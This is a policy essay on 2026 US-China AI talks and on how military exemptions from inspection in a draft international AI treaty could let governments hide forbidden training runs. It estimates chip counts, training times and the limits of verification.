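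Excluding military AI from the remit of the UN's scientific panel on AI did not win American support. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, although under the previous president it had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which also exempts defence.

### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An earlier meeting between the two governments, in Geneva in May 2024, focused on military applications. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes that meeting as a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials.

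The 2026 talks started with trade and companies instead. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Bessent would lead the American side. A Fudan University analysis noted that trade negotiators were coordinating the AI discussions and expected them to focus on export controls and model governance. Asia Times expected frontier-model risks and intellectual property protection to top the agenda.

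China's public conditions also concerned companies. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in August a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television demanded proof, before any "substantive" talks, that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The demand suggests that Beijing would want any inspections to be equal. But it is hard to know what else China wants, because the government had not publicly set out a clear agenda, according to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

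At their September summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Unless the governments settle this, each can decide for itself whether to report a military accident, without needing a formal exemption.

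*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that the arrangement has no way to verify or enforce compliance and would not restrain either country's AI. Lonergan prefers to judge it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to start a war by accident. Anything more ambitious would need officials to run it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

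### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picked a single target by itself would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second.

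No written statement from the talks records the agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", without mentioning armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that agreement. The agreement between Trump and Xi is therefore weaker evidence than the earlier one.

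Human involvement can also mean very little in practice. Wan and colleagues give the example of an American missile that destroyed an Iranian school in February 2026. They cite a *Military Times* investigation that identified a likely cause in Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, which had processed old data classifying the school as a military compound. According to Wan and colleagues, the people involved effectively deferred to the system.

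On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports. The wording is uncertain. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also suggests that he objected to international rules. Opposing "globalist" regulation would be a more direct rejection of a treaty, though a president who opposed all robust regulation would presumably oppose a strict treaty too. Trump also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

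In Shenzhen, the American president opposed strict rules for AI in general, while the treasury secretary presented a rule for military AI as one of the trip's main achievements. Supporters of a military exemption expect governments to accept limits on civilian AI more readily than limits on their armies, but the American position was closer to the opposite.

The difference probably comes from how much each rule would restrict the United States. A 2012 Pentagon directive already called for human judgement over the use of force, so the Shenzhen rule might change little. A cap on training would hold back the companies that give the United States its lead, and Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

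### Chinese documents on military AI

China has supported rules for military AI in official papers, though it has sometimes defined them narrowly. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal and indiscriminate, operates without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be switched off, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with an off switch would not meet that description. China also said that year that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

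A 2021 position paper urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. In a passage that Lonergan quotes, it warned of "strategic miscalculation" and "escalation of conflicts". These risks are reasons to negotiate about military AI, but the paper contained no offer to let foreign inspectors examine military AI systems.

Xi Jinping's recent statements mention monitoring but do not refer specifically to armies. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his call at a conference that year for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. MIRI wants an international agreement and selected the quotations to show that China might join one. The quoted passage does not specify whether China would monitor itself or let others do it.

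In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to endorse a non-binding declaration on military AI at an international summit in Spain, although about 35 other countries endorsed it. The declaration would not have required inspections of any country's military bases, so objections to inspections cannot explain the two governments' refusal.

### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

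American and Chinese experts have gone further than their governments in proposing rules for military AI. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, written by an American and a Chinese author, proposes steps the two countries could take. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) summarises recommendations from unofficial talks meant to inform both governments. Jiang of Fudan University, one of the experts, proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack the systems that control them. Jiang also suggested protecting energy, finance and healthcare infrastructure.

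Jiang also proposed a military hotline, in case one country's defensive AI responded automatically to suspicious activity in its networks and the other country mistook the response for an attack and retaliated. Another proposal was a common definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both governments could use the phrase while allowing their machines very different degrees of autonomy. Bessent's varying descriptions of the Shenzhen agreement show why a common definition would be useful.

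These proposals cover military AI, but compliance would be extremely hard to verify. To confirm that no AI system could launch a nuclear weapon, a foreign inspector would have to study the host's nuclear command system, which is among the last things either country would show a rival. A hotline, by contrast, needs no inspectors. The victim of an attack on a command system might notice it without inspections, but would still have to work out whether a person had ordered it.

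### Rules without inspectors

The 2026 talks point towards US-Chinese agreements that cover military AI through promises about how armies use it, with no checks on whether they comply. In practice, this would resemble an exemption from inspection.

Promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons can be useful even if neither side fully trusts them, because each government has its own reasons to keep that control whatever its rival does. A cap on AI training would be harder to maintain on trust alone, because a country that obeyed it could fall behind one that secretly did not. The United States and China could therefore sign several agreements on human control without coming any closer to opening a military data centre to inspectors.

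If the two countries negotiated a cap, the United States would probably insist on the right to refuse inspections of sites it considered sensitive. Congress has given the president that right for chemical inspections, and the government rejected the biological protocol partly to protect secret work. It is less clear that the United States would demand a scope exclusion. It has accepted complete bans on chemical and biological weapons for its own forces, but it had renounced biological weapons before the convention existed, and it could defend itself without chemical ones. It has no comparable wish to give up advanced military AI, so it may be less flexible about AI than its acceptance of those bans suggests.

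China would almost certainly demand any veto that the United States kept for itself. It might also seek a strong say over who could order an inspection, but its record supports only a guess about that. Negotiators could learn more by first asking each government for the number of advanced chips its armed forces hold, much as New START's two sides exchanged lists that inspectors then worked from. A government that refused to give even a total would be unlikely to let inspectors in to count the chips.

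## How much forbidden work exempt data centres could hide

If the United States kept the right to turn inspectors away from sensitive sites, the risk to other countries would depend on how many AI chips it ran there and how long those chips would need to complete a forbidden training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement is a good test case because it sets exact limits.

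### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Smaller runs need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site only if they exceed 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The developer must also give officials supervised access to its code and all its training data. An intelligence agency that trains models on intercepted calls might object to that requirement more than to the cap.

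Scher and colleagues set the threshold for banned training runs slightly below the compute used for near-frontier models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. A run just above the threshold would therefore break the agreement but might not produce a dangerous model.

A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers have published many of them, so no agreement could withdraw them.

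The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities applies to each cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by fast connections, or work together on a job, so an owner can't avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster on paper. The limit is meant to make a forbidden run on unmonitored chips too slow to be worth trying.

### From sixteen chips to 100,000

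An earlier version of the treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It website, rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. Chips never reach their top speed throughout a training run, partly because they have to wait for data from one another. If they average 40% of it, the time in seconds is

*time* = *training FLOP* ÷ (*number of chips* × 990 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4)

Sixteen chips would perform about 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and take five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Larger clusters are much faster:

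| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

These times assume that the chips run day and night on a single job and that large clusters are as efficient as small ones. They leave out the experiments that developers do before a big run. An army with poor engineers might get only 20% of the chips' top speed, which would double every time. Scher and colleagues instead assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of top speed, and find that 16 chips would need only two years. An army with 10,000 chips would break the cap within a week under either set of assumptions.

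The 1,000-chip row is the most worrying for a negotiator. A cluster that size could break the cap in a month but is only a tenth of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

### Better algorithms

As algorithms improve, the FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, a fixed FLOP cap would allow stronger models every year, and an exempt cluster would become more dangerous even if it added no chips.

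Suppose that some dangerous capability takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train today and that an army has 10,000 exempt chips. If the army starts training now, the run will take eight years. If it waits two years, the same capability will take only a ninth as much computing and the run will last less than 11 months, so the army will finish in just under three years in total.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of average progress at once.

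The draft would slow this down by restricting research on algorithms. But if the exemption covered research as well as chips, military laboratories could continue this work. Many useful experiments need only a few chips, so even a small exempt laboratory could find better algorithms that make every other exempt chip more useful.

### The share of chips under inspection

Ten thousand chips are about 0.05% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. An agreement could inspect the other 99.95% and still leave one government with enough chips to break the cap every three days. Whether the exempt chips are enough for one violation matters more than their share of the world's total.

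High detection rates at inspected sites can mislead in the same way. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden runs at inspected sites, while spies and satellites would catch 20% at exempt sites. Since nearly all chips are in inspected sites, the average detection rate across all chips is close to 95%. But a government that wants to cheat will choose an exempt site, where its risk of being caught is only 20%. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that 20% risk has to be enough to deter it. Better inspections elsewhere would still deter companies, which have no exempt site to use.

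### How much computing governments are planning

Neither the United States nor China seems to publish how many AI chips its armed forces and intelligence agencies use. American construction plans give a rough idea of the scale.

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in computing for the US government. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across three cloud services, for top-secret, secret and sensitive but unclassified work. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100s, that could power roughly 1.3 million H100s. Civilian agencies will use some of this capacity, and some will go to supercomputing other than AI. But if the exemption covered only 1% of the capacity, the 13,000 exempt chips could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a little over two days.

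The Army is also bringing data centres onto its bases. It has chosen the investment firm Carlyle for a site at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data-centre company CyrusOne for one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The companies will pay for and run the buildings. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the leases last 50 years. An Army official quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026) said the aim was about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss by 2027. That could power around 100,000 H100s, which could exceed the cap in seven hours if all were used for one run.

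In November 2026 the Army offered land on nine more bases (Cook 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). It wants companies to build power plants there, preferably with commercial data centres alongside, and will accept proposals until 18 January 2027.

All of these are plans, and much of the space on Army land may go to commercial customers. Even so, a tenth of the Fort Bliss target would be 10,000 chips.

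The Chinese figures are much less detailed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 1.12 million of the world's frontier chips have Chinese owners, but the figure does not separate military from civilian use. An exemption for 1% of these chips would cover about 11,000, again enough to exceed the cap in three days.

### Counting chips from outside

Defenders of an exemption have a good reply to some of this. Outsiders can limit what an exempt site could hold without going inside, by counting everything else:

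*exempt or hidden chips* = *chips made* − *chips at inspected sites* − *chips destroyed*

The draft agreement would provide most of the numbers needed to estimate how much forbidden work exempt data centres could hide. Each member would have to submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, and their serial numbers where available. Broken chips would count as working until officials had overseen their destruction. Monitors at chip factories would record new chips, including those for classified programmes, which have to buy from the same few manufacturers as everyone else.

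A small error in a large total can hide a lot of chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses. A count this rough might reveal that an army had taken 2 million chips, but it would certainly miss an extra 1,000.

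The chip count should become more accurate over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years and those that monitors have tracked from the factory would gradually replace the untracked ones. But if algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, the number of chips needed for a given capability would fall 81-fold in four years. The count might not improve fast enough to catch these smaller dangerous clusters, unless the limits on research slowed the improvement in algorithms.

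Intelligence services can help by watching the largest sites. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all four smaller ones. A 2023 estimate found between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for a large intelligence service to study individually. It also found 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for 100 H100s.

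Those results are for buildings that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood the stakes.

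If outsiders know about an exempt site, they can use its power supply to estimate the most computing it could do. A site with a 10-megawatt connection can't run 100,000 H100s, although newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Analysts would have to add up the capacity of all a country's exempt sites, because developers can spread one training run over several places, such as the data centres with 5,000 chips each in Scher and Thiergart's example. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

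Outside monitoring could therefore support an exemption if a forbidden run needed hundreds of thousands of chips, but it is far too imprecise for a cap that a run on 1,000 chips can exceed in a month.

### A cap on exempt compute

An agreement could let each member keep a fixed number of chips away from inspectors. To be safe, the number should be low enough that all the exempt chips, working together for a long time, would still stay within the training limit. At 40% of its top speed, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year. A one-year standard would give these allowances:

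| Limit on training runs | Exempt chips that would reach it in a year |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 80 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 800 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 8,000 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 80,000 |

Under the draft agreement's cap, a defence ministry could keep fewer than 80 chips, which would be almost useless to an army that wants a 100-megawatt data centre. Some other proposals are much looser. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four limit training, one at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, one at 10<sup>25</sup> and two at 10<sup>27</sup>. At 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the allowance would be nearly 80,000 chips, which an army might accept. But that limit would also let everyone train models with a thousand times as much computing as the draft allows.

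The two looser proposals also limit a computing system's speed, one to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s and the other to 10<sup>20</sup>, which are about the top speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. If all of an army's exempt chips had to fit within the lower limit, they would need eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The limit would have to apply to the army's total, because otherwise the army could build several permitted systems and use them together.

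An allowance that was safe in the first year would have to shrink as algorithms improved. If they improved threefold a year, an allowance of 80,000 chips would have to fall to about 27,000 after one year and 9,000 after two. A ministry that had just paid for a data centre would resist closing most of it. The draft agreement lets the head of its technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change expires after 30 days unless the agreement's council approves it. The United States and China would each have a veto on that council, so either could block a lasting cut to its own allowance.

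Inspectors would also have to count chips at the gate to check that the army stayed within its allowance, as they could under a version of the submarine-fuel rules. A government that refused even this count would in effect be asking for an unlimited allowance.

### Moving chips across the line

A cap on exempt chips would do little good if a ministry could borrow civilian ones. Ten thousand civilian chips moved to a military base could exceed the draft's limit in a few days. The requirement for 14 days' notice and prior approval would make an open transfer difficult. An army could still claim that it had lost chips in combat, where nobody could witness their destruction. Negotiators could require such chips to count against the army's allowance until it produced the remains.

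A military agency that rents chips in an inspected commercial data centre is less of a problem, because inspectors can treat its work like any other customer's, with methods such as confidential computing to protect the contents.

A rule against moving chips needs a clear boundary, and some American government computing already has one. heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* reports that Amazon's government services are physically separate from its commercial cloud. Inspectors could count the chips going into the government buildings and keep checking the commercial ones.

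The Army's leases are harder to classify. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the Army will receive computing power in return for its land. In the long run, it wants sites that combine commercial computing with sensitive military work. An exemption for everything on a military base would let a company escape inspection by renting space there. Exempting only the Army's own chips would prevent this, but inspectors would need to enter part of the site. The narrower exemption is clearly better, and the Army could make it easier to apply by keeping its chips in a separate building.

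### Moving models across the line

Government models are much harder to separate from commercial ones than government chips are. According to insideHPC's *AWS to Invest up to $50B in AI Supercomputing* (2025), agencies using Amazon's new government capacity will have access to Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's own Nova models, along with tools for training and customising models. These models come from the same companies that supply other customers, even though the government's data centres are in separate buildings.

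*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap between civilian and military uses of AI as unusually small, and notes that many weapons rely on models and tools from civilian research. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their earlier bans on military use, and that executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir have joined a new US Army unit. In China, the policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately joins the two sectors, and the law requires companies to help the security services when asked.

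A ban on bringing civilian models into exempt sites would therefore cut armies off from their main supplier, and they would almost certainly reject it. If the models are allowed in, an army can continue training a finished model instead of building one from scratch. The draft limits such further training to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but 10,000 exempt chips could reach that limit in seven hours.

A ban on taking models out of exempt sites would be more practical. Inspectors at a commercial data centre could ask for the training record of any large model they found. A model from an exempt site would have no record they could check, so the company would have to explain where it came from. This would make it harder for a company to have an army train a forbidden model on its behalf. It would not stop the army from using such a model, and employees could still take what they had learned to a new job.

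### The NSA and cryptography research

Events in December 2026 showed that intelligence work and commercial research now overlap closely. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration then asked the companies to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. OpenAI and Anthropic later said in a joint statement that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat.

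Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA disputed accounts of a request to pause. The nature of the request is therefore uncertain, but the companies' statement confirms that commercial laboratories had made discoveries of obvious interest to a code-breaking agency.

An exemption for intelligence work could give a government a reason to take over forbidden research. The United States, for example, might place a company's project under the NSA's authority and then tell inspectors that the chips were exempt, even if the same people kept working in the same building. An agreement could prevent this by fixing the list of exempt sites in advance and requiring the other members to approve any addition.

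VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased commercial models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes delays them. If so, the American government already restrains some risky work in secret, and might restrain its own exempt projects too. Such restraint would make the world somewhat safer, but it would not reassure China, which could not see it and would have no reason to assume it existed.

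### Which agreements could survive an exemption

An agreement meant to stop companies, criminals or terrorists from training dangerous models could work even with a large exemption. Inspectors would still monitor commercial chips, and 100,000 chips on an army base would not help a terrorist group unless the group was allowed to use them or stole a model trained on them. The agreement would need good security at exempt sites and a firm rule against hosting commercial projects there.

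An agreement meant to stop the technology from spreading could survive if only the leading powers were exempt, as with nuclear weapons. But if every member could claim the exemption, a government could break the draft's cap in a month with only 1,000 exempt chips, and the agreement would fail at its main task.

If the aim is to restrain the United States and China themselves, an exemption would defeat a cap as strict as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because any exempt stock of chips large enough to interest a defence ministry could be used to exceed the cap quickly.

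Defenders can fairly answer that an army could break a cautious cap without building a catastrophic system. If danger began at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, an army with 10,000 exempt chips would still be years away from it, and that delay could be worthwhile. This is the strongest argument for a small exemption with a strict, shrinking allowance, but it doesn't support exempting government computing on the scale now planned in the United States. If Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts powered H100s that all worked on one training run, they would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about three weeks.
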